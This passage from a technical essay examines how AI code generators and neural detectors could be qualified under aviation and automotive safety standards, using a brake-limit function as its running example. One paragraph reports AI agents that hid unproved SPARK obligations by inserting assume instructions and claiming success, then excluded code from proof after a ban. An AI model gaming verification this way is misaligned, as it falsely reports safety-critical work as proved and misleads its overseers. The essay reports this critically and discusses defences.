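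The line between criteria 2 and 3 is less obvious, and it matters for detectors. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, gives the example of a tool that checks whether source code follows the project's coding rules. If the team uses the result only to show that the code follows them, criterion 3 applies. If the team also skips another check because the tool found nothing, criterion 2 applies. DO-178C relies on several layers of verification, each of which may catch what another missed, so a team that removes a layer has to show more about the tool. A team that can't meet TQL-4 can still qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim credit only for the check that the tool performs.

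### Cars and industrial equipment

The car standard, ISO 26262, covers tools in part 8. A team first evaluates each tool, then qualifies it if the evaluation shows a need. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* describes the evaluation's two ratings, tool impact and tool error detection. Tool impact is TI1 if the team can argue that a malfunction of the tool could not affect safety, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if the team is highly confident that something would prevent or detect a wrong output, TD2 if its confidence is medium, and TD3 otherwise.

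The two ratings determine the tool confidence level, or TCL. Despite the name, a higher TCL means that the tool needs more scrutiny. A tool is at TCL1, which requires no qualification, if it cannot affect safety or if the team would almost certainly catch its errors. If the tool could affect safety, medium confidence in catching its errors gives TCL2, and lower confidence gives TCL3.

ISO 26262 offers four methods of qualifying a tool at TCL2 or TCL3:

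- The team can point to a record of earlier use.
- It can evaluate the process by which the supplier developed the tool.
- It can validate the tool, mainly by testing it.
- It can use a tool whose supplier developed it in accordance with a safety standard.

For a TCL3 tool used on the most safety-critical functions, the standard recommends the last two most strongly. *Validation* can be simple in practice. To qualify a tool that looks for violations of safety properties, *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) treats it as a black box and runs it on a set of test cases.

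The aircraft rules depend on whether the team verifies the tool's output. Partial checks also count under the car rules, which depend on how likely the team is to catch an error. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts tools into three classes. A tool is T1 if its output can't contribute to the executable code, T2 if it could miss a defect but not create one, and T3 if its output contributes to the executable code.

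*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) explains that a tool's user is responsible for qualifying it, although the vendor may provide a kit with descriptions, requirements and test reports, and that the qualification holds only for a specific application. A vendor could therefore help a car maker qualify a detector, but couldn't sell one already qualified for every car.

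### The brake function under both sets of rules

Aircraft have brakes too, so suppose that `limit_brake_request` is going into an aircraft at level A as well as into a car. What the rules require depends on how the team uses the code model:

| Use of the code model | Aircraft, level A | Car |
|---|---|---|
| A generator writes the function, and the team fully verifies it | No qualification | TCL1, no qualification |
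| A detector checks the function, and the team also reviews it as usual | No qualification | TCL1, no qualification |
| A detector's verdict replaces the review | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the team also drops other checks | TCL2 or TCL3, unless later checks would almost certainly catch what the detector misses |

**A generator with full verification.** The generator could insert an error, as it did in the example, so its tool impact in the car is TI2. If the team's verification would catch such errors, the team can still claim TD1, and the tool then needs no qualification. The five tests that the faulty function passes would not support that claim, but a range check at each exit would for this kind of fault.

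The team also needs to know which code to verify. Seres recommends tracing everything an unqualified model generates and recording whether someone has reviewed it, because generated functions look like any others once they are in the project. At AUMOVIO, code goes through similar steps whether a person or a model wrote it. According to Zinovyeva and colleagues, the company accepts code by reviewing it, tracing it to a requirement and checking it before it enters the project.

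If a team adds a detector to its normal review and claims nothing based on the verdict, the aircraft rules don't require the detector to be qualified. In car software, the detector could miss an error, but the reviewer would have the same chance of finding it as before, provided the review stays the same. Reviewers who have already seen a pass may look less carefully, so a team could hide the verdict until the review is finished.

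The engineer with too much code wants to use a detector in place of review, and for aircraft software that detector needs to be qualified. TQL-5 is enough if the detector's verdict replaces only the review of the source code. The team writes down what it needs the detector to do and tests whether the detector does it in the environment where the team uses it. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a tool that proves properties of programs, lists what DO-330 would require before that tool's results could count in a certified project. The list includes a document on the tool's intended behaviour and the limits of its coverage, a verification plan, a process for handling anomalies, and controls to ensure developers use the qualified version.

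Qualification at TQL-5 does not require an explanation of how the detector reaches its verdicts. The Forum for Aeronautical Software describes it as "a full black box approach", which requires no evidence of how the tool was developed. The detector's opacity therefore does not prevent its qualification at this level.

The harder part is writing a requirement that the detector can meet. "Flag every function whose result can leave its stated range" is a suitable requirement, but the detector fails it because it did not flag the brake function. "Flag 95% of such functions" is a weaker requirement, which the team could test by planting faults. But Cofer says qualification is meant to provide at least as much confidence as the process the tool replaces, so the team would need evidence that its reviewers catch no more than 95% of these faults. The certification authority would also have to agree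 that a percentage is good enough.

Two companies rule out qualification altogether. Seres, whose company sells AI software for aerospace projects, calls it "currently not feasible for LLMs". Qt's *AI Productivity without Certification Risk*, which advertises a code checker with no AI in its analysis, makes a similar claim about generative models. Both may be right about most current models, but neither gives a reason that would exclude a detector at TQL-5. Qt also tells customers that every tool involved in safety-relevant verification must be fully qualified, which is stricter than the rules.

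In the car example, the detector's TCL depends on the checks that come after it. If a tester later tries every value around both limits, the team might still claim TD1 for this kind of fault. If the five tests are the only later check, a missed fault at 101 would end up in cars on the road, so the detector is at TCL3. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) predicts TCL2 or TCL3 for many machine-learning tools, because their errors are hard to detect by other means. The paper covers tools for building and testing neural networks, but its reasoning also applies to a detector that replaces a review.

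The team would then choose among the four qualification methods. Validation is the most practical because the team can run the detector on functions with known faults. A record of use would also help if it covered the same version and similar code. None of the four methods requires explaining individual verdicts, although an explanation could help the team decide which faults to test for.

### Where the rules do ask how a tool works

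Opacity becomes a serious obstacle at TQL-4 and stricter levels, where, according to Cofer, a tool has to meet essentially the same objectives as the safety-critical software itself. On the aircraft's brakes, a code model used as a generator would be at TQL-1 if nobody verified its code, and one used as a detector would be at TQL-4 if the team also relied on its verdict to skip some tests.

At TQL-5, the team can limit its tool requirements to the functions it needs. Pothon explains that at TQL-4 the requirements must already cover all of the tool's functions and features, with additional detail about its architecture. Somebody then has to verify that the tool complies with them. The developer of a neural detector could describe its layers and training but could not list all its functions, because nobody specified them. For example, the developer may not know whether the detector reacts to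 the word `limit` in a function's name.

At the strictest levels, the developer also has to measure structural coverage, which shows whether the tests have run every part of the tool's code. This works for a conventional checker because each rule has its own code, so if no test triggers the rule about numerical limits, that rule's code never runs. In a neural network, the program that multiplies the numbers is short and runs in much the same way for every input. Because the detector's behaviour depends on the weights, one test could run almost all of this program and still reveal almost nothing about the detector.

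The Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that, from TQL-1 to TQL-4, a tool used to develop or verify another tool also needs qualification if nobody verifies its output. For a code model, this would probably include the training software, because its output is a set of weights, which nobody can check by reading.

Token-level explanations would not fill these gaps, because they describe what influenced one output, while the objectives concern the whole tool. A description of the mechanisms inside a model would be closer to what the assessor needs, but researchers have produced such descriptions only for small models and simple tasks.

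DO-330 allows a team to avoid the problem. Cofer suggests that a team could qualify a separate program at TQL-5 to verify the generated code, instead of qualifying the code generator at TQL-1. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, studied a related idea for model checkers, which are complex programs that check whether a system can ever violate a requirement. The model checker writes out a proof of its claim, and the team qualifies a separate program that checks the proof, rather than qualifying the model checker. This could also work for a code model that produced a proof along with the brake function, even if the model remained a black box.

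Using two different detectors is a less certain way to avoid qualification. DO-330 gives dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative to qualification, but Pothon points out that it doesn't define what a team gains from using them, so certification authorities may give different answers. Cofer answers "Probably" to the question of whether either of two tools that check each other needs qualification.

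### New versions and varying output

A qualification applies to a particular version of a tool, and researchers disagree somewhat about when a changed tool must be qualified again. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) states that every new version must be requalified, a slow and expensive process that fits badly with models that change quickly. *ESBMC* says that each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need requalification.

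The official text is closer to the second view. EASA expects a team introducing a new tool version to carry out a change impact analysis, which identifies what the change affects and what the team has to do about it. For a conventional checker with a list of changes, the team might only have to repeat a few tests. Retraining a detector can alter its response to any function, and there may be no list of changes that would let the team rule out an effect on numerical limits. In that case, only repeating the whole validation would be convincing.

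If a vendor changes the model behind an online service without telling its customers, the team can't begin the analysis. A team that replaces review with a detector would therefore need a fixed version of the model, either under a contract with the vendor or with the weights stored on its own computers. It would also need to keep the settings and prompt unchanged, since a different prompt can change what the model detects.

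Variation between runs is easier to deal with. A team can often make a model choose the most probable token every time, and fix the software and hardware it runs on. The detector should then give the same verdict for the same text. However, these steps don't remove the sensitivity to spacing and names described in *TokDrift*, so the validation would have to include many versions of each planted fault, with different names and layouts.

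A team whose generator needs no qualification is in a much better position, because the team verifies and stores the code itself. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, DO-178C still expects developers to assess their tools' known problems and deal with those that could harm the aircraft's software. It also expects them to analyse the effect of switching code generators or changing a generator's options. Those rules were meant for conventional generators, but a new model version or prompt could reasonably count as such a change.

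### What regulators mean by explainability

Regulators write about explainability mostly in connection with learned components, which are models that run inside the finished product, such as a network that recognises pedestrians. Engineers have no program text to check for these components, so an account of the model's behaviour is worth much more than it is for a function in C.

The French white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the difficulties of certifying systems that use machine learning. Its working group included engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railways. The group named two basic differences from ordinary software: machine learning involves chance, and data rather than instructions determine its results. It then identified seven challenges: explainability, probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability,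 data quality, robustness and verifiability.

Delseny and colleagues considered only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before anyone uses them. Their seven challenges are a research agenda, not requirements, and they did not write rules for development tools. Two of the other challenges, specifiability and verifiability, are closer to the difficulty with the detector at TQL-4 than explainability is. An engineer might have a perfect explanation of every verdict but no complete statement of what the detector is supposed to do.

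Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* and found no published standard that dealt specifically with certifying machine learning. They also described Overarching Properties, an alternative to DO-178C that the FAA had introduced. A developer would have to show that the intended behaviour is right, that the software has that behaviour, and that anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm. Explainability is not one of these properties, though an explanation might help to show one of them. Tambon and colleagues thought the approach was hard to enforce without a clear checklist, and it had not been widely adopted.

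EASA has since developed its guidance furthest. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. It distinguishes what pilots and other users need during operation from what engineers and investigators need before and after it. An attribution score alone would probably not meet this definition. In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07.

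The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan rather than a set of requirements. It separates AI that has finished learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn, because a regulator can examine the first kind in a fixed state. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, which also concerns systems on board the aircraft, describes both agencies as still developing their guidance. It reports that explainability supports certification by helping engineers investigate unexpected results and helping regulators judge whether to trust a system in more dangerous roles.

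ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, is the exception because it covers both kinds of use. It classifies AI by its role, and one role is helping to develop a safety-related system. But a technical report gives information and ideas, so a team can't claim compliance with it as it can with ISO 26262.

As of late 2026, the rules for software tools still predate today's code models. The FAA lists as active *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), its circular accepting DO-178C and DO-330, and EASA's equivalent dates from the same year. Car makers use the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, whose clauses 11.4.5 and 11.4.6 cover tool evaluation and qualification methods. An engineer who wants to use the detector's verdict in place of a review must satisfy these rules, which call for requirements, tests and version control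 before any explanation.

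## If the code is verified, does the model need explaining?

The safety standards let a team use an unqualified generator that nobody can explain, provided the team verifies the generated code. Opacity in general could be handled the same way, by judging the code and ignoring how it was made. *AI for software engineering* (Meyer, 2025) proposes combining the creativity of AI with formal specification and proof. Assessors have never asked how a programmer's brain produced a function, and a valid proof holds regardless of who or what wrote the code. AI systems can now write such proofs in bulk, which makes this position much stronger than it was a few years ago.

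### How a proof catches the faulty limit

A proof needs an exact statement of what the function must do, called a contract. For the brake function, the contract in words is: return 0 if the request is below 0, return 100 if it is above 100, and otherwise return the request unchanged. In SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proof, the contract is part of the function's declaration:

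```ada
function Limit_Brake_Request (Request : Integer) return Integer
  with Post => Limit_Brake_Request'Result =
    (if    Request < 0   then 0
     elsif Request > 100 then 100
     else  Request);
```

`Post` introduces a postcondition, which must be true whenever the function finishes, and `'Result` stands for the value the function returns. Suppose the function's body makes the same two comparisons as the C version, including the faulty one with 101.

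SPARK's proof tool, GNATprove, does not run the function. It turns each way of finishing into a logical question, called a proof obligation, and gives the questions to solvers, which look for values that would break the contract:

| Way of finishing | Requests that get there | Value returned | Requests that break the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First `return` | Below 0 | 0 | None |
| Second `return` | Above 101 | 100 | None |
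| Third `return` | 0 to 101 | The request | 101 |

The third obligation fails because the contract requires 100 for a request of 101 and the function returns 101. GNATprove reports the failure, often with the value that causes it. If the developer corrects the comparison, only requests from 0 to 100 reach the third `return`, and the proof covers every possible input.

Testing could also check every input to a function that takes a single 32-bit integer. The integer has about 4.3 billion possible values, so at a million tests per second, trying them all would take a little over an hour. With a second 32-bit input, trying every combination would take about 585,000 years. A proof doesn't have to try each combination separately because it deals with whole ranges of values at once.

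A proof obligation can fail even when the code is correct, because the solvers may not find the proof. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* describes how a new version of a prover may fail on correct code that an older version accepted. The team loses time when this happens, but no faulty function ends up in a car as a result.

### Models that write proved code

*AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, an AdaCore post from 26 November 2026, presents GNAT Foundry, a product that pairs AI-written code with SPARK proofs. AdaCore says the product "proves every line". The company sells SPARK tools, so it benefits if customers distrust AI-written code without a proof.

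The slogan could also mean less than a customer might expect. Without a postcondition, GNATprove still checks for errors that would stop a program or corrupt its data, such as numbers too large to store. The faulty brake function has no such errors, so if nobody had written the contract, GNATprove would accept the function even though it returns 101 for a request of 101.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives more detailed evidence from secunet, a German security company that uses the same proof technology. AI agents there wrote and proved security software in SPARK, including encryption and a secure messaging client, and GNATprove discharged 49,280 proof obligations. For one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, supervising the agents took about six hours, while a junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times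 less effort than proof by hand, but bases this on a single comparison.

Partway through, Philipp switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and saw no change in quality. This is good evidence for judging the code alone, because GNATprove applied the same checks to both models' code, whereas explanations of GPT-5.5's outputs would not have shown anything about Claude's.

But most of the collection has a weaker guarantee than the brake function's full contract. For the newer encryption schemes and all the communication protocols, GNATprove proved only that the code has no run-time errors. For a smaller set of components, such as hash functions, the mathematics was simple enough to specify, and GNATprove proved that the code computes the right result.

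*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models can write a program and its proof from a given contract. The tasks used three languages: Dafny, which has a built-in prover; Verus, which adds proofs to the programming language Rust; and Lean, which mathematicians also use. A model usually had five attempts per task and saw the error messages after each failure.

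| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.2% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The low Verus figure may be more relevant to embedded code than the Dafny figure. Bursuc and colleagues point out that Verus programs use fixed-size machine numbers, so the proofs must account for overflow. The tasks were small, typically under 100 lines, and the models date from 2025.

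Newer systems do better where a comparison is possible. On DafnyBench, a model receives a finished program with its contract and adds the hints that the prover needs. The best success rate was 68% in June 2024, and Bursuc and colleagues reached 89% with one model the following year. *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7%. Progress in Verus and Lean is harder to track because neither has a standard benchmark for code, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes.

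AI has also written proofs for software that people use. In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) reports that Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* says that a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. The work exposed a fault in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, so ordinary tests would be unlikely to find it.

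### A proof is only as good as its specification

The assurance case for the brake function claimed that its output lies between 0 and 100 for every possible input. In SPARK, this would be a shorter postcondition:

```ada
Post => Limit_Brake_Request'Result in 0 .. 100
```

GNATprove would reject the faulty function under this contract too. But it would accept a function that always returns 0, which would leave the car without brakes.

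The longer contract rules this out, but it can also be wrong. If a generator misread the requirement and wrote 101 in both the contract and the code, the proof would succeed. The proof would also succeed if the next part of the controller expected tenths of a percent. The function would correctly return 100 for full braking, but the car would apply 10%.

Philipp found mistakes of this kind in code that had passed every proof obligation. The FrodoKEM program converted messages correctly only for the scheme's smallest setting, and published test values for the larger settings exposed the fault. In a program for SSH, a protocol for secure connections, the agent swapped two fields in the calculation of an encryption key. When the program communicated with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, the connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted packet failed. Nobody had specified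 the order of the fields, so no proof obligation covered it.

When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% had contracts that were too weak and another 15% had contracts badly translated from another language. Roughly a quarter of the sampled solutions were therefore valid proofs of something other than the intended property. Automatic translation caused many of these problems, so a team that wrote its own contracts might do better.

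Someone still has to compare the contract with the requirement. This is easier than reviewing the code if the contract is much shorter, as it is for a complicated sorting program whose contract only requires it to return the same items in order. The brake contract has the same three cases as the code, so checking it takes about as long as reviewing the function. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that the designers of a whole application can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

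A written explanation could help here. If it gives 101 as the upper limit the generator used, a reviewer can compare that number with the requirement and correct the contract.

### What the proof leaves out

A brake controller may have to respond within a few milliseconds, but a proof that it returns the right value doesn't guarantee that it will be fast enough. AxDafny proved programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming contest tasks. The researchers translated these programs into Python and ran the contest's own tests. Only 6 passed, while 44 took too long and 2 used too much memory. Python is slow, which probably explains some of the failures. None failed because of a wrong answer, but a program that ran out of time may not have reached a test it would have got wrong.

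Most proofs also concern the source code, while the car runs machine code, so Philipp's proofs would not reveal a mistake introduced by the compiler. Proving the machine code itself correct solves this problem, as Anthropic and Theorem did for their libraries and Google DeepMind did for the encryption library of Signal, a messaging app. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the Signal proof took 5.3 million lines of Lean, and that the system flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to check.

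Proofs about machine code depend on a model of the processor and its surroundings. Anthropic's proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time in a simulated Linux environment. A brake controller must also handle sensors, interruptions by other tasks and electrical faults, so its engineers would need to test it on the real hardware as well.

Verified software can still have faults in the parts that the proof does not cover. *Who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) describes an experiment in which a Claude agent ran a compression program more than 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the code that had been proved in Lean, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the software that the program runs on. It also found a way to make the program unavailable through an unverified part. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan,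 2026) describes verified code together with its specifications, trust assumptions and limitations, and an assessor would need the same information about the brake controller.

### When one model writes the code and the tests

Review and testing have to cover whatever the proofs leave out. In *Tool integration provides AI with the guardrails needed for embedded code generation*, Camacho and Krilenko (2026) say that a model may produce hundreds or thousands of lines a day, more than developers can properly review. Both work for Parasoft, which sells testing tools, but the problem they describe is real. They suggest AI could also help write the tests.

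Generating the code and its tests with the same model saves time, but one misunderstanding can then affect both. A generator that wrongly uses 101 as the upper limit may also write a test that expects a request of 101 to return 101. Philipp warns about this risk and relied on tests against other people's software, such as OpenSSH, as an independent check.

Mutation testing can show whether a set of tests is too weak. A tool makes small changes to the code and counts how many of them cause a test to fail. Gabriela Moreira, head of the software company Quint, recommends it in TechRadar's *'Whatever you try to fix breaks things even more'*. Suppose the brake function is correct and the tool changes the upper comparison from 100 to 101. The tests with −5, 0, 50, 100 and 150 still pass, so the team needs to add a test at 101. But the tool can't determine the correct output, so it won't correct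 a test that wrongly expects 101.

Philipp suggests having independent agents write programs and tests from the same standard. This revives N-version programming, an old technique in which separate teams write the same program and the system compares the results. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same input in about three cases per trillion.

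Programs written by different people do not fail independently, however. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of them. If the failures had been independent, any two typical versions would have failed together on about one input in two million, but joint failures were far more common. Two agents built on the same model have even more in common than two programmers, so a team would need evidence that the agents' mistakes differ.

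Agents also sometimes get code to pass verification without proving it. When an agent in Philipp's project could not prove some obligations, it inserted an instruction for GNATprove to assume they were true, then reported success. Philipp banned this use of the instruction, but the agent then excluded parts of the code from proof. Someone who searches the code can easily find both tricks, but excluding code is sometimes legitimate, so a person has to judge each exclusion. Bursuc and colleagues used a script to reject known tricks before counting a solution as a success.

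Even rare cheating would matter in a large project. An agent that cheated on one function in 100 would cheat on about ten in a project with 1,000 separately generated functions. A team can reduce the risk by keeping the contract, the tests and the proof settings where the agent can't change them.

### How much can testing show?

Suppose a piece of software fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent and represent real use. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure probability that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that gives such a record a 5% chance:

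```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n        (for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p)
```

If the software completes n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most about 3/n. After 1,000 such trials, it could still fail about three times in 1,000.

The same calculation applies to hours of operation. Engineers who want to show that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours must run it for about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the time to 34 years, but the count starts again if someone changes the software.

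Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in 1993 for a slightly different target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise thinks that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

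A proof avoids this limit because it doesn't sample inputs. But no proof covers the whole brake system, and testing can't show that the rest is reliable enough. Standards therefore also call for evidence about the process: how the team wrote its requirements and controlled changes, and who reviewed the code. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, while stating that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

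Process evidence can show that several different checks had a chance to catch each kind of mistake, although it does not prove that software is safe either. The advice to ignore how the code was made therefore goes too far. For a generated brake function, the assessor would want to know who compared the contract with the requirement, whether the tests came from an independent source, and whether anyone had turned off part of the proof. The team can answer these questions without explaining how the model chose its tokens.

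### Why a detector is harder to check

When a detector reports a fault, the engineer can often check the report by running the code on an input that should trigger the fault. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known bugs in which Anthropic used this kind of check. Anthropic counted a bug as found only if the model supplied an input for which the faulty and repaired versions gave different results.

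Checking many vulnerability reports still takes a lot of work. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) says outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of 23,019 possible vulnerabilities by May 2026. Of those reviewed, 90.8% were real, but they were probably not a random sample.

A verdict of "no defect found" comes with no input that engineers can run to check it. In Anthropic's test, Claude Mythos 5.2 reviewed the source code alone and found 15 of the 21 bugs in three attempts at each. Some of the 15 may have been in its training data. Of the nine bugs that no model could recall without seeing the code, it found only five. The team building the brake controller could not tell from a clean verdict whether the function was sound or contained a bug like those the model missed.

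Telling the model which rule the code had to obey made a large difference. The older Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs when it reviewed the code alone and 20 when it also had the rule. When asked for an informal argument that the code was correct, it found 8 without the rule and all 21 with it. A team could therefore improve its detector by writing such rules as contracts. But once the team has a contract for the brake function, it can give the contract to a prover and get an answer that covers every input.

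A detector can also miss faults that a proof exposes. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that proof work on Monad, a blockchain, found bugs that a review by Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. These are selected examples, so they can't show how often this happens.

"Nothing found" can mean something more definite when it comes from a conventional analyser. Embedded Computing Design's *Embracing Static Analysis in the AI Era* (2026) contrasts a model's probabilistic review with tools that systematically examine every line. If such a tool calculates every value that the brake function could return and finds none above 100, the result supports the claim that the function never returns more than 100. A code model could offer similar support by producing a proof with its verdict.

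Without a proof, the engineer can judge the detector only by its record on other code, and the 3/n limit applies to that record too. To check the detector's verdict on this function, she has to review, test or prove the function herself.

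## What transparency evidence would an assurance case need?

If the detector's result will replace part of a review, the team needs an assurance case for the detector as well as for the brake function. Safety engineers have already included explanations in assurance cases, mostly for medical models.

### Explanations in a medical safety argument

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, wrote a partial safety argument for a neural network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, and if they leave it in too long, the patient risks pneumonia. The network scored 0.923 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, which is easier to understand,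 scored 0.827, so the researchers chose the network and explained it afterwards.

They used three kinds of explanation:

- **Influential training examples.** They trained one version of the network with patients who had needed the tube back within 48 hours, and one without. The versions disagreed about one test patient, and the version trained with those patients was wrong. Three of them were among the 15 training examples that had done most to worsen the prediction, so the team left the whole group out.
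- **Feature scores.** A method called DeepLIFT ranked the network's inputs. The patient's level of sedation came first and the oxygen setting second, while age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero, as clinicians would expect.
- **Counterfactuals.** For one 78-year-old patient, the smallest edit found that reversed the prediction changed five of the 25 inputs. Jia and colleagues took this as a sign of robustness.

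The branches of the argument on data quality and software correctness were empty, and the robustness branch rested on a single patient. Jia and colleagues concluded that explanations are valuable in a safety case but not sufficient, and that clinical trials would often be needed as well. They also said that a team should regenerate the explanations whenever it updates the model.

The feature scores are weaker evidence than they look because they support the argument only if they are faithful. Jia and colleagues gave reasons for choosing DeepLIFT but did not test its faithfulness on this network. Agreement with clinicians shows that the ranking is plausible but does not establish that it is faithful. The influential examples were more useful because they led to a decision about the training data that the team could check by comparing the two versions.

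*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) offers a reusable outline for arguing that a model is interpretable enough for its use. The team has to show that it chose the right method, that the explanation reaches the right people at the right time and place, and that they can understand its format. To justify the method, the team must show that it explains the right thing and is faithful enough to the model.

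Their example is a DeepMind system for eye disease. One network turns a scan into a map of the tissues, and another makes a diagnosis from the map. Nobody can follow either network, but clinicians can inspect the map because they also identify the tissues before they diagnose. A code detector could copy this design. A model would write down the range of values that each `return` in the brake function can produce, and a short conventional program would compare the ranges with the limits. For the faulty function, the model should give the third range as 0 to 101, and an engineer would recognise that the function is wrong. The model might write 0 to 100 instead, but the engineer could test that claim against the code.

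Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, puts explanations in a wider set of evidence. Burton's main example is a network that recognises pedestrians, but the four categories also suit the detector:

| Burton's category | Example for the detector |
|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the failure rate | How many known faults it misses |
| Evaluation of the model's weaknesses | Where its misses cluster, and whether small edits change its verdict |
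| Measures during operation | A later test that tries values around each limit |
| Measures during design | Choosing better training data, or giving the detector a narrower task |

Burton lists heat maps and other explanations under the evaluation of weaknesses. These explanations may not measure anything that leads to a failure, but they can strengthen other analyses. Normally no category of evidence is convincing alone.

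For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts on explainable AI and certification. They concluded that explanations help developers find biases and failures, but expected them to have limited impact on certification because it needs comprehensive and correct information. Gigiu's more ambitious paper, *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), maps methods such as SHAP and LIME to the documents that England's health service requires for clinical software. Its worked example is a simulated warning system for sepsis, so it shows where an explanation could be filed, but not whether the explanation would be right.

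### What carries over to code models

The ventilator network had no exact specification because nobody can write down when every patient is ready to breathe unaided. Comparing the network's inputs with clinical knowledge partly made up for this. The brake function has a contract, and the team can determine with certainty whether a given version violates it.

Feature scores are also easier to interpret for models that make predictions about patients than for models of code. Every patient has a sedation level, so the score for sedation can be meaningfully averaged across patients, and a doctor knows whether sedation should affect the prediction. Functions don't share a fixed list of features, and the same token, such as `101`, can be a fault in one function and correct in another.

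Experiments are much easier with code than in medicine. The team can run the detector on a thousand altered copies of a function without harming anyone, so it can often test directly what a medical team would have to infer from an explanation. Like a medical team, it still needs evidence about data, robustness and model versions, and it must check that explanations are faithful.

### An assurance case for the detector

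Suppose the team wants the detector to take over only the search for wrong numerical limits in short C functions. People still review everything else and deal with the detector's alerts. The main claim is that this change leaves the risk of a wrong limit reaching the car acceptably low. It could rest on eight smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What a token-level explanation adds | What would defeat the claim |
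|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 wrong limits | No misses on 2,995 representative faulty functions | Nothing about the rate | A miss, or test functions unlike the project's code |
| Harmless edits don't hide a fault | Verdicts on renamed and rearranged copies | Ideas for which tokens to edit | A fault that gets through after a renaming |
| People review the code in which the detector is weak | Miss rates for each kind of fault and function | Hints about tokens that it ignores | A cluster of misses in code that nobody had excluded |
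| The team uses the version it tested | Stored weights or a contract for a fixed version, with the prompt and settings | Nothing | An unannounced update or an edited prompt |
| The detector had not seen the test functions | Training-data records and a search for near copies | Nothing reliable | A test function in the training data |
| Investigators can reconstruct any verdict | A log of the code, prompt, settings, version and output | A place to start looking | A missing entry, or a rerun with a different verdict |
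| The explanations are faithful enough for the team's purposes | Blind tests with planted cues and faults | This claim is about the explanations themselves | Highlights that do no better than random ones |
| People notice when the detector is wrong | Their decisions on a mixture of right and wrong outputs | It may help or mislead them | More wrong outputs accepted when explanations are shown |

The team can drop the claim about faithfulness if it makes no use of explanations. It can't drop any of the others.

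### How many faults the test needs

The miss rate is the most expensive claim to support. The zero-failure calculation for software testing also applies to a detector, with each faulty function counting as one trial. To claim a given miss rate with 95% confidence, the team needs this many faults without a single miss:

| Highest miss rate claimed | Faults needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
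| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

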